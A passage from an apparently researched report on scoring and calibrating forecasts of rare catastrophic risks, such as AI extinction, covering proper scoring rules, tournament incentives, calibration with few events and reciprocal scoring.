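The logarithmic score separates very small probabilities more sharply than the Brier score does, but it has no upper limit. If the event happens, someone who said 0.1% scores 6.9, and someone who said 1 in 30 million, the college graduates' median for AI extinction when they answered in odds, scores 17.2. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.002. Someone who said zero gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, and their average stays infinitely bad however well they forecast afterward.

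Metaculus deals with this by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. The further a forecaster's reported probability is from their actual belief, the larger their expected loss, so someone whose belief falls outside that range does best by entering the nearest permitted number. The limits keep the incentive sound but lose information. For example, the site could not record the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.0001% for AI causing human extinction by 2030, which is one-thousandth of its minimum.

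A programmer might instead accept any forecast and cap the penalty. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that this makes the logarithmic score improper. Suppose the cap is the penalty for a forecast of 0.1%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1 in 2,000 gets the same penalty if the event happens whether she reports 1 in 2,000 or zero, and zero scores slightly better if it doesn't. The formula implies that this incentive to report zero extends beyond 0.1%, to anyone who believes the probability is less than about 0.27%. The Brier score needs no such cap, because it can never exceed 1.

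### Choosing a rule for risk estimates

The logarithmic score is the better of the two for distinguishing a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it wherever the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, and Metaculus uses it because its forecasts are meant to cover rare events with large consequences. The score is also easy to interpret. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that adding it up over independent questions ranks forecasters by the probability they gave to the full set of outcomes that occurred.

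The disadvantage of the logarithmic score is that one surprise can decide a ranking. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 0.1% chance, he receives the same penalty as for ten questions on which he said 50%. If he has answered only a few dozen questions, a single unlucky outcome may outweigh all his other forecasts, and his record is then little evidence of his skill.

Averaging Brier scores across common and rare events can also hide skill at predicting the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with 50 coin tosses and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the coin tosses, so her average score is 0.125. Another says 5% on every rare event but has some insight into the coin tosses, which lowers his score on them from 0.25 to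 0.15. His average is about 0.10, which is better than hers even though only she could tell which rare events would happen.

The logarithmic score narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Suppose he achieves his 0.15 by correctly sorting the tosses into chances of 82% and 18%. He then improves on a know-nothing forecaster by 0.22 per coin toss, and she improves by 0.20 per rare event. Anyone interested in rare harms should therefore report the scores for them separately. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared a wide range of such rules on real forecasts of world events and found that the conclusions varied greatly with the choice of rule.

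Weighted rules offer more control over how forecasts are scored. For example, an agency might halt the release of an AI model whenever the forecast probability of serious misuse exceeds 1%. That threshold makes sense if missing a real danger counts as a loss of 99 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. If the true probability is 2%, a forecast of 0.1% leads the agency to release the model, with an expected loss of 1.98. Any forecast above 1% leads it to halt the release, with an expected loss of 0.98. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* uses the term "elementary" for rules like this, which score a forecast by the decision it leads to. They are proper but not strictly proper, since forecasts of 2% and 90% lead to the same decision and get the same score.

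Adding elementary scores over many thresholds produces a rule that is sensitive across a range of probabilities. If the penalty at each threshold *t* is 1 − *t* for a miss and *t* for a false alarm, weighting all thresholds equally produces the Brier score. Only 1% of its weight lies at thresholds below 1%, which is why it is so insensitive there. The logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], so the range from 0.1% to 1% gets nearly as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%.

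An agency that would act at some probability between 0.1% and 5% could put all the weight on that range. The resulting score has an upper limit, and within the range only an honest report gets the best expected score. But the agency has to choose the weights before the forecasts come in, which means deciding how much worse a missed catastrophe is than a false alarm. People can reasonably disagree about that, and those who do will rank the same forecasters differently. Publishing the weights at least makes the agency's judgment visible.

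### Prizes for the top few

The proofs above assume that forecasters want the best expected score, but a contest that pays only its winners gives them a reason to maximize their chance of winning instead. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament with prizes for the top three, in which a forecaster who knew the true distribution behind each question faced 30 less accurate rivals. She finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when she reported honestly, 16.2% when she distorted one forecast, and 17.3% when she distorted two. Distorting her forecasts made her score worse on average but also more variable, which raised her chance of a score good enough to win a prize.

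The effect in that simulation was much weaker once the tournament had about ten questions, but longer contests help only if the questions are largely independent. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which someone secretly tosses a fair coin, and the result determines whether every later toss in a long series has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and has an expected logarithmic score of 0.69 per toss, where lower is better. A gambler who always says 2/3 expects 0.64 if the first toss made heads more likely and 0.87 if it didn't, which averages to 0.75. But if there are two gamblers, one always saying 2/3 and the other 1/3, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster, and adding tosses makes this more likely.

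Questions about AI closely resemble this example. A tournament might ask about next year's benchmark scores, company revenues, cyber incidents and new laws, and the speed of AI progress would affect most of the answers. A contestant who answers every question as if progress were certain to be fast, or certain to be slow, has a better chance of first prize than one who allows for both. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he chose his answers to maximize his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. The winner of such a contest has probably been both skilled and lucky, so sponsors who treat the winner's next forecast as the best available will tend to get an overconfident one.

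Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes by lottery and giving forecasters more tickets for better scores, so that a higher score always improves the chance of winning. Metaculus has moved some way in this direction. Since March 2024 it has based prizes on Peer scores, which measure how far a forecaster's logarithmic score exceeds the average of the others. Each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain calculated from past tournaments that the best forecaster would take 21% of the money on average under the new system, compared with 41% under the old one.

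Metaculus describes its prize system as "essentially proper" for a large number of independent questions. But the system squares a forecaster's total score to set her prize weight, which still leaves some reward for gambling. A forecaster with a sure total of 100 has a prize weight of 10,000. If she gambles on an even chance of 40 or 150, her expected total drops to 95, but her expected prize weight rises to 12,050. Metaculus reduces the weight of questions that it judges highly correlated, which should help, though it is hard to see how anyone could do this fully for a tournament about AI.

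Leaderboards can also distort which questions people answer. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should avoid every question whose true chance lies between 20% and 80%, because even if she knows that chance exactly, she should expect answering to worsen her average. The old Metaculus points had the opposite effect, giving ambitious users a reason to forecast on everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported complaints that some forecasts were certain to gain points however wrong they turned out to be. Metaculus replaced the points in November 2023. When it tried ranking people by average Peer score, the leaders were lucky users who had answered fewer than five questions. It now counts anyone with fewer than 40 questions as having scored zero on the missing ones.

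### Questions that can end early

A platform's own arithmetic can make a proper rule improper. GJ Open averages a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the life of a question, subtracts the crowd's median score, and multiplies the difference by the share of possible days on which the forecaster had a forecast in place. Sempere and Lawsen show what goes wrong if a question ends as soon as the event happens. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year and resolves as no. If the event happens, the forecasts from those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. The forecaster's expected score for reporting *p* during the two weeks and zero afterward is

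0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²,

which is lowest at *p* = 74%. Someone who believes 10% should report 74%. By the same formula, someone who sees a 1% chance on the first day of a two-year question, and none afterward, should open with about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, apparently because they entered 1% as 1.)

Most questions about AI harms, such as "Will an AI-assisted cyberattack cause $1 billion in damage by 2030?", can resolve as yes on any day but as no only at the deadline, so the flaw would push estimates of the risk upward. Sempere and Lawsen saw this kind of pattern in GJ Open's forecasts of whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, which they considered too high at the start. They doubt that people inflated their forecasts deliberately. Forecasters may simply learn from experience that high early forecasts earn better scores.

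Fixing the weight of each day in advance solves this problem. If the two weeks count for 2/52 of the score whichever way the question resolves, the best report in the example is again 10%. Metaculus does this by giving a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date, so its users often wonder why they get so few points for being right. GJ Open's explanation of its scoring, last updated in August 2023, still includes the multiplication by participation and contains no correction for questions that end early.

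The flaw also affected the tournament in which superforecasters first proved themselves, run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem at the time, but the other participants voted against correcting it. It also said that the superforecasters' current in-house platform uses a proper rule. Sempere and Lawsen estimate that exploiting the flaw could have improved a score by 10% to 20%. Good Judgment puts the superforecasters' lead over other research teams at 35% to 72%, so they would probably have won even without any gain from the flaw.

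Long deadlines can distort reports even when the scoring formula is sound. On CSET-Foretell, another forecasting site, a user commented on a question about antitrust suits against large technology companies. He said that a yes would soon earn him many points, while a no would come only years later, when he would probably have stopped caring about his score. For questions about extinction, a yes can never earn a forecaster points, so the bias is toward no. Scoring such forecasts requires methods that don't wait for the outcome.

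### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Scoring also depends on recording the outcome correctly. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, has repeatedly resolved questions incorrectly or controversially. They also cite error rates of 1% to 5% when software resolves automatically generated questions by searching the web.

Such error rates matter little for an event with a 40% chance and a great deal for a rare one. Suppose 2% of questions resolve the wrong way at random, and a forecaster believes that an event has a 0.1% chance. The question resolves as yes if the event happens and the judge gets it right, or if it doesn't happen and the judge gets it wrong. The probability of this is 0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.02, or about 2.1%, and reporting that number gives the best expected score under both rules. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is 0.102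 for reporting 2.1% and 0.146 for reporting 0.1%. The 2.1% is an honest probability that the question will resolve as yes, but it is 21 times the forecaster's estimate of the risk.

A forecaster who doesn't want to adjust every answer can set a minimum and a matching maximum for their reports. Paleka and colleagues calculate the best minimum for a set of questions whose true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If a share *e* of the questions are resolved wrongly, the minimum is 2*e*/(1 + 2*e*), which is about 2% for an error rate of 1%, 4% for 2%, and 9% for 5%. With this even spread, the minimum and maximum gain the forecaster less than 0.001 per question at an error rate of 2%. At the same error rate, in a set of only 0.1% risks, moving every report to 2.1% would gain about 0.044 per question. The incentive to adjust reports is therefore strongest for the questions where people most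 want to read small probabilities literally.

Errors about AI harms may not be random either. A security firm might credit AI with an attack that people carried out unaided, which would raise the best probability to report. Or investigators might never learn that attackers used a model, which would lower it. A forecaster who believes an AI-assisted attack has a 1% chance, and expects investigators to miss half of such attacks, should report 0.5%.

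## How can calibration be checked when the events are rare?

A forecaster who reports her beliefs accurately may still give probabilities that are too high or too low. Checking this requires comparing many of her forecasts with what happened. About a hundred questions can reveal large errors in forecasts near 50%, but risks of 1% or less require hundreds or thousands, and forecasts about AI have no record of that size. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the main weaknesses of work on when AGI will arrive.

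### The calibration plot

Suppose a forecaster answers ten yes/no questions, saying 10% on five and 80% on the other five. One of the events she gave 10% happens, as do three of those she gave 80%. To draw a calibration plot, an analyst sorts the forecasts into groups called bins, here one for each probability the forecaster used. Each bin becomes a point, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis.

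| Bin | Forecasts | Average forecast | Share that happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| High | 5 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

If she were perfectly calibrated, both points would lie on the diagonal, where the share equals the forecast. Her low point is above the diagonal and her high point is below it, which is typical of overconfidence.

The expected calibration error reduces the plot to one number by multiplying each bin's gap by the share of forecasts in that bin and adding the results. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. With five forecasts per bin, much of this could be due to chance. Even if 10% were the right probability for her low bin, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of the five events would happen. Small bins therefore give even a perfectly calibrated forecaster a calibration error above zero.

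A cruder check is to ignore the bins and compare the average forecast with the overall share of events that happened, here 45% and 40%. *On Individual Risk* (2014) calls this a minimal "sanity check". Anyone who believes their own probabilities must be practically certain of passing it in the long run, so failing it discredits the forecasts, but passing it proves little. An analyst can also compare counts. Her probabilities add up to 4.5 expected events, and 4 happened. For rare events, this comparison is often the most informative thing to calculate, since most bins will contain no events.

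### Splitting the Brier score

The forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0.225. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split such a score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty.

The calibration error in this formula is the average *squared* gap, 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025. Discrimination measures how far the share in each bin is from the base rate, which is 40% because four of the ten events happened. It is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4)² + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the events and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The total is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225.

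If she had said 20% and 60% instead, her calibration error would have been zero and her score 0.20. Someone who says 40% on all ten questions is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, like the forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every day. He scores 0.24, which is worse than the overconfident forecaster's score, because his forecasts don't separate the likelier events from the less likely ones. *Calibeating* (2022), which merges the last two parts of the split into one called refinement, concludes that calibration is useful but is the wrong way to identify experts.

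Calibration alone can be an especially misleading measure of forecasting skill when events are rare. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hundred questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. Someone who gives every cardinal 1% has perfect calibration, because one in a hundred is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her calibration is worse, because one of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% rather than 10%, and none of the others do. But her Brier score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099), and so is her logarithmic score (0.032 against 0.056). A calibration figure for rare events therefore needs to be reported with a proper score.

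### How many questions a small probability needs

Suppose someone gives a probability below 1% to each of *n* independent questions, and all of them resolve as no. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = −3.0. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

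| Claim about the true rate | Questions needed, all resolving as no |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 60 |
| Below 1% | 300 |
| Below 0.38% (XPT superforecasters on AI extinction by 2100) | 790 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 30 million (the college graduates' answer in odds) | 90 million |

If one of the events happens, supporting "below 1%" takes about 475 questions instead of 300. The bound also applies only to the average rate. If none of 300 events happens, one of them could still have had a 50% chance while the other 299 were impossible.

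Telling two forecasters apart can take fewer questions. Suppose two forecasters answer a hundred independent questions about other rare events, and one always gives 0.38% while the other always gives 3%. These are the XPT medians for AI extinction. Each "no" favors the lower forecaster by a factor of 1.03, the same as a century without extinction would. These factors multiply, so a hundred "no" answers favor the lower forecaster by a factor of about 14. Someone who began with no preference would then be about 93% confident in the lower forecaster.

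Each "yes" favors the higher figure by a factor of about 8. If one of the hundred events happens, the lower figure still leads, but only by a factor of 1.8. If two happen, the higher figure leads by a factor of about 4.6. Which figure leads after a hundred questions can therefore depend on one outcome, and on whether a judge recorded it correctly.

Serafini and colleagues recommend that researchers check, before collecting outcomes, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. Their earthquake example uses a true chance of 0.1% and between 2,000 and 20,000 cases. With 2,000 cases, a forecaster who says 0.1% expects two earthquakes and one who says 0.2% expects four, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 20,000 cases, they expect 20 and 40, and the outcome will usually show who was closer.

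### Why real tests are weaker

The arithmetic assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. Suppose a hundred AI harms can happen only if some dangerous capability arrives, in which case each has a 30% chance. A forecaster who gives the capability a 10% chance will give each harm 3%, and one who gives it 1.27% will give each harm 0.38%. If all hundred questions resolve as no, by far the most likely reason is that the capability didn't arrive, which the first forecaster gave a 90% chance and the second 98.7%. The hundred questions are in effect one question about the capability, so the result favors the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.1. With independent questions, the factor would have been 14.

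Repeated forecasts on the same question inflate the apparent sample in a similar way. If a thousand people give an event a 1% chance and it happens, a calibration plot will show a thousand errors from one event. The number of separate events is a better guide to how much a plot can show.

Wide bins can hide errors completely. Suppose a bin from 0 to 10% holds 500 forecasts of 1% and 500 of 9%, and the events in each group happen 5% of the time. The average forecast and the share of events that happened are both 5%, so the bin's point falls exactly on the diagonal, even though the events rated at 1% happened five times as often as forecast. The XPT's estimates of 0.38% and 3% would also share a bin of this width.

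An alternative is adaptive binning, which sets the boundaries so that each bin holds a similar number of forecasts. Zou, Xiao and colleagues use it to plot crowd forecasts in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. It helps where forecasts are plentiful, but if people rarely forecast below 1%, the lowest bin will still span several percentage points. Even with narrow bins, 0.1% and 1% look almost identical on an ordinary plot, but a logarithmic scale makes a tenfold error visible.

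The squared gap in Murphy's split and the Brier score as a whole have the same weakness. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) makes a similar split for proper scores in general, so analysts can split the logarithmic score instead.

Finally, tournament results depend on which questions the organizers choose. IARPA, whose tournament made the superforecasters' reputation, wanted difficult questions and left out events it judged less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Forecasts below 5% in its data must therefore come mostly from people who disagreed with that judgment or who lowered their forecasts as news came in and the deadline approached. Giving a 1% chance to a government falling by Friday, when it has already survived for months, is a different task from giving a 1% chance to something that has never happened.

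Choosing questions after the fact can distort a calibration check more. Suppose a thousand possible harms each have a 5% chance of happening by 2035, and five of them happen within a year. An analyst who then uses only resolved questions will find five forecasts of 5% that all came true, because the other 995 questions can't resolve as no until 2035. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in a published set of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. At least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of scoring. Questions written from old news reports have a related bias, since journalists seldom report that nothing happened.

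### How people have done on unlikely events

The largest published test is *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), which analyzed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions from IARPA's tournament. It measured confidence as the probability each person gave to the outcome they considered most likely. On average, people were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, a close match for questions chosen to be hard.

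Calibration was worse at the extremes. When people were 95% confident, they were right 90% of the time, so outcomes they gave a 5% chance happened about 10% of the time. They claimed certainty in 7.8% of all forecasts and were right in 84% of those, so outcomes they had ruled out happened 16% of the time. Accuracy dropped near 100% confidence in every experimental group, including people with an hour of training in probability. Highly confident forecasts were especially inaccurate when made early in a question's forecasting period.

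Superforecasters seem to do better. In *Superforecasters*, a white paper from the company that sells their forecasts, Karvetski (2021) compared 219 of them with 14,179 users of the public site GJ Open on the same 108 questions. When GJ Open users gave forecasts near zero, averaging 0.4%, the events happened 6.5% of the time. Karvetski describes this pattern as "notably absent" among the superforecasters. On average, superforecasters' forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by 1.4 percentage points, and GJ Open users' forecasts by 6.8 points.

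He concludes that readers can take a superforecaster's probability at face value. The evidence for this is good for forecasts of 20% or 70% on questions lasting some months, but thin for forecasts below 1%, even though the analysis draws on 167,622 forecasts. If superforecasters had said 1% on all 108 questions and none of the events had happened, the upper bound on the true rate would still have been 2.8%. Some questions had several possible answers, but the extra outcomes are not independent. The average gap of 1.4 points is also more than three times as large as 0.38%.

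Metaculus offers more questions but few long-range ones. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* counted 2,337 resolved questions up to March 2023, of which only eight had forecasts from five years before resolution that could be scored. The average outcome was 0.365, counting no as 0 and yes as 1, so rare events can't have made up most of the set. In a reply to *Is there any information on how well-calibrated the community predictions are*, a Metaculus user who had analyzed the site's data mentioned strong overconfidence in predictions below 20%. This result is informal, but it agrees with the findings for GJ Open's users.

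Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) suggests that unlikely events may be easier to judge than near-certainties. An unlikely event often needs one particular chain of causes, whereas a "sure thing" can fail in many ways nobody listed. Which description fits AI extinction is unclear, because a 1% chance of extinction is also a 99% chance of survival. People who worry about AI tend to think survival could fail in many ways, while skeptics think extinction would need an improbable sequence of events.

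### The dispute over tail risks

Tetlock and Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme events, disagree about whether skill on questions with middling probabilities carries over to rare events. Taleb and his coauthors called superforecasting a "masquerade" because tournaments of short-run questions cannot estimate the probability of extreme losses. They argued that better forecasts of ordinary changes are worth little if forecasters miss the one change that matters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that estimating such probabilities was never the program's purpose, and that anyone who decides which catastrophes to prepare for already relies on rough probabilities. But they conceded that nobody had tested whether superforecasters' selection and training prepare them for tail risks, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink toward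 zero as events become rarer. Neither side knows how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears.

Their own illustration shows why discrimination helps less when events are rare. They set an alarm threshold at which superforecasters flag half of the events that will happen and, mistakenly, 16% of those that won't. To catch the same half, ordinary forecasters mistakenly flag 31% of the events that won't happen. If half of all the events happen, 76% of the superforecasters' alarms are correct. If only 1% happen, about 3% are correct, which is still twice the 1.6% for ordinary forecasters but means that almost all the alarms are false. This calculation generously assumes that superforecasters are as skilled at predicting rare events as common ones.

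Forecasts of slow-moving events provide some direct evidence. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about changes with low base rates over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help people forecast uncommon events over long periods, but success on one subject doesn't guarantee success on another.

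The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the XPT, cannot yet show whether forecasts of rare events are calibrated. By the time of its accuracy report, 38 of its questions had resolved. Even if all 38 had been about rare events and none of those events had happened, the upper bound on their average rate would have been about 8%.

### Getting more from few events

Researchers can test how people handle small numbers by asking about known frequencies, as Karger did with bee and wasp stings. The answer to that question is about 1 in 50,000, so a single reply of "1 in 500" is enough to show a hundredfold error, without waiting for thousands of yes/no questions to resolve. But such questions don't test how well people estimate a risk that has no base rate.

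Forecasts of quantities also contain more information than yes/no answers. A researcher can ask for a full distribution of the damage from next year's worst AI-assisted cyberattack, rather than only whether it will cost more than $10 billion. Comparing such forecasts with actual losses over many years or countries shows whether large losses happen more often than predicted, even if none reaches $10 billion. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) develops ways to check whether forecasts give extreme outcomes too little or too much probability. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also favor full distributions for tail risks. The method works best when the largest events are bigger versions of smaller ones, as with floods. If AI would cause extinction in a different way from any smaller incident, even a perfect record of forecasting cyberattack costs would provide little evidence about the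 accuracy of extinction forecasts.

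## How can a forecast be scored when its outcome is decades away or never comes?

Suppose a tournament promises to score forecasts of human extinction by 2100 once that year is over. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* and reports *p* will get a Brier score of *p*² if humanity survives. If humanity dies out, nobody will calculate her score and she won't be there to receive it. The penalty of (1 − *p*)² in that case was her only reason not to understate the risk. Without it, her expected loss is

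(1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is lowest at *p* = 0 for any belief short of certainty. Someone who thinks extinction has a 50% chance should report zero, and so should someone who thinks it has a chance of 1 in 30 million.

A different scoring rule wouldn't help. If a forecaster can collect a score only when humanity survives, her expected score is (1 − *q*) times a function of her report, where *q* is the probability she assigns to extinction. Her belief changes the size of the expected score but not which report makes it best. An organizer could choose a function that gives the best score to a report of 3%, but then everyone would report 3% regardless of what they believed. Bets on extinction have the same flaw.

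Disasters that leave survivors cause a milder version of the problem. If a forecaster believes the probability of disaster is *q*, and has a chance *s* of surviving it and still caring about her score, her best report under the Brier score is *qs*/(*qs* + 1 − *q*). Someone who shares the XPT experts' 12% estimate for AI catastrophe and sets *s* at 90% would do best to report 10.9%. If she sets *s* at 50%, because such a disaster would probably also end the tournament, she would do best to report 6.4%.

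Forecasters have little incentive to understate small risks. If an honest forecaster reports 3% instead of zero and humanity survives, this worsens her score by only 0.0009. The larger problem is that the tournament gives her no reason to spend a week on the question instead of a minute. She will also never find out how well she did, since a participant who was 40 during the XPT would be 118 in 2100. Researchers have therefore tried scoring forecasters on things that can be checked much sooner, namely other people's forecasts and earlier events that bear on the long-run risk.

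### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring takes the first approach. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which an organizer recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two independent groups. Each member's score depends on the squared distance between her forecast and the other group's median. If she says 3% and that median is 2%, the squared distance is 0.01², or 0.0001. The organizer can pay her as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question is about 2100.

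People who are trying to match each other's forecasts have no obvious reason to report the truth. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared investors to entrants in a newspaper beauty contest who choose the faces they expect other entrants to choose. To examine the problem, Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number.

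An equilibrium is a set of answers from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. This game has three, one for each number. If Bob and Charlie both say zero, Anna loses the prize by saying anything else, however good her model is. To rule out the equilibria that take no work, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know at least one player does so, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume that everyone expects people who do the work to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work themselves, so 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

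The last assumption is hard to accept for AI extinction, because the XPT's superforecasters and experts remained far apart. A forecaster who expects careful people to disagree can't find the other group's median just by being careful. The argument also depends on a prize that requires everyone's answers to match. When the target is a group's median, one diligent forecaster like Anna hardly moves it in a group of 50. If most of the others give the quick-search answer, the median will be that answer, so the organizer needs diligent people to make up most of each group.

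A more formal model in the same paper gives each forecaster a noisy clue about the truth. She wants to be close to the truth, with weight *a*, and close to the other forecasters' average, with weight *b*, which increases with the prize. Her best report is

(*a* × her estimate of the truth + *b* × her estimate of the others' average) / (*a* + *b*).

In the model, everyone's clues are right on average. A forecaster who has only her own clue therefore expects the others' average to equal her estimate of the truth, and she reports that estimate. A bigger prize makes her work harder, because a more precise clue brings her closer to both the truth and the others' average.

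Suppose she believes the risk is 3% but expects the other group's median to be 0.4%. By the same formula, she should report 1.7% if the weights are equal, and 0.66% if the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth. In this case, a larger prize makes her report a worse guide to what she believes.

### A test on questions with known answers

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people from an online survey panel, after excluding 195 who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. For each, they gave a best guess (the value they thought equally likely to be too high or too low) and four other percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

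The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In one group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In another, the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a superforecaster panel. In the control group, five people would win by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed to be closest to the actual outcomes. The table gives each group's median error, scaled so that the control group's average is zero and lower numbers are better.

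| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (lottery) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People's best guesses were about as accurate under reciprocal scoring as when scored against outcomes (p = 0.40 for the difference), and both groups were clearly more accurate than the control group. The two groups also put in similar effort, spending a median of 44 minutes under reciprocal scoring and 41 when scored against outcomes, compared with 37 in the control group.

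Across all five percentiles, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored against outcomes (p = 0.03). This would be a concern for risk estimates, which are about the extremes of a distribution, but the measure is flawed. It adds up the squared distance from each percentile to the outcome, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by entering the same number five times. The reciprocal group may have done worse partly because its members gave wider ranges, which could have been more honest.

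The experiment does not show that the method works for forecasts of extinction. Participants tried to match superforecasters who were themselves trying to match the outcomes, so the target still depended on real events. On a question about 2100, each group would be trying to match another group that was doing the same. The test questions also covered quantities with plenty of recent data, four weeks ahead. In a second study, Karger and colleagues came closer to the extinction case by having two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimate how 13 policies or bundles of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. They judged the resulting ranking sensible in hindsight, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the government did not adopt.

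The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its forecasts of AI extinction by 2050 and 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues had proposed "shadowing", in which participants answer a long-run question and also predict the other team's median answer to it. The organizers can score that prediction within days. A person can therefore put the risk at 3% while predicting that the other team's median will be 0.4%. But the quick reward depends only on the prediction about the other team, and the person's own estimate still can't be scored until the outcome is known.

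### Other scores based on peers

Reciprocal scoring penalizes a minority view even when everyone who holds it is sincere. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to avoid this. Respondents give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be, and they earn points if their own answer is more common than the panel predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel say the risk is above 1%, but the panel had predicted that only 20% would. Each person who gave that answer scores ln(30/20), or 0.41, and each person who chose "1% or below" scores ln(70/80), or −0.13. Respondents also earn points for predicting the panel's answers well.

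The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so each respondent should expect their true opinion to be the one whose popularity the panel underestimates. Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest, which was its aim, but honest answers can still be wrong.

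Proxy scoring is simpler. The organizer applies an ordinary rule such as the Brier score but uses a crowd's combined forecast in place of the outcome. Individual errors partly cancel out in a crowd, so the organizer can identify careless forecasters before any question resolves. But if the crowd is wrong, a forecaster who disagrees with it for good reasons gets a poor score.

### When everyone shares the same mistake

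Peer-based scores can fail badly, as the college graduates' forecasts of AI extinction show. Their median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the question changed form. If an organizer had split them into two groups and used reciprocal scoring each time, a member who gave the median answer each time would have scored almost perfectly in both rounds. The scores measure agreement within a format, so they can't show which format produces better estimates.

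Karger and colleagues reply that the method is meant for forecasters with strong records. If a participant knows that the others were well calibrated in earlier tournaments, she has no reason to expect them to be biased and adjust her answer accordingly. This is reasonable for questions like those in the earlier tournaments. But she has no such record for extinction, and she would not notice a bias she shared with the others anyway.

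They also consider a forecaster who has read an important article in a language that few others know. If she expected the other team to miss it, she would do best to ignore it. To prevent this, they suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

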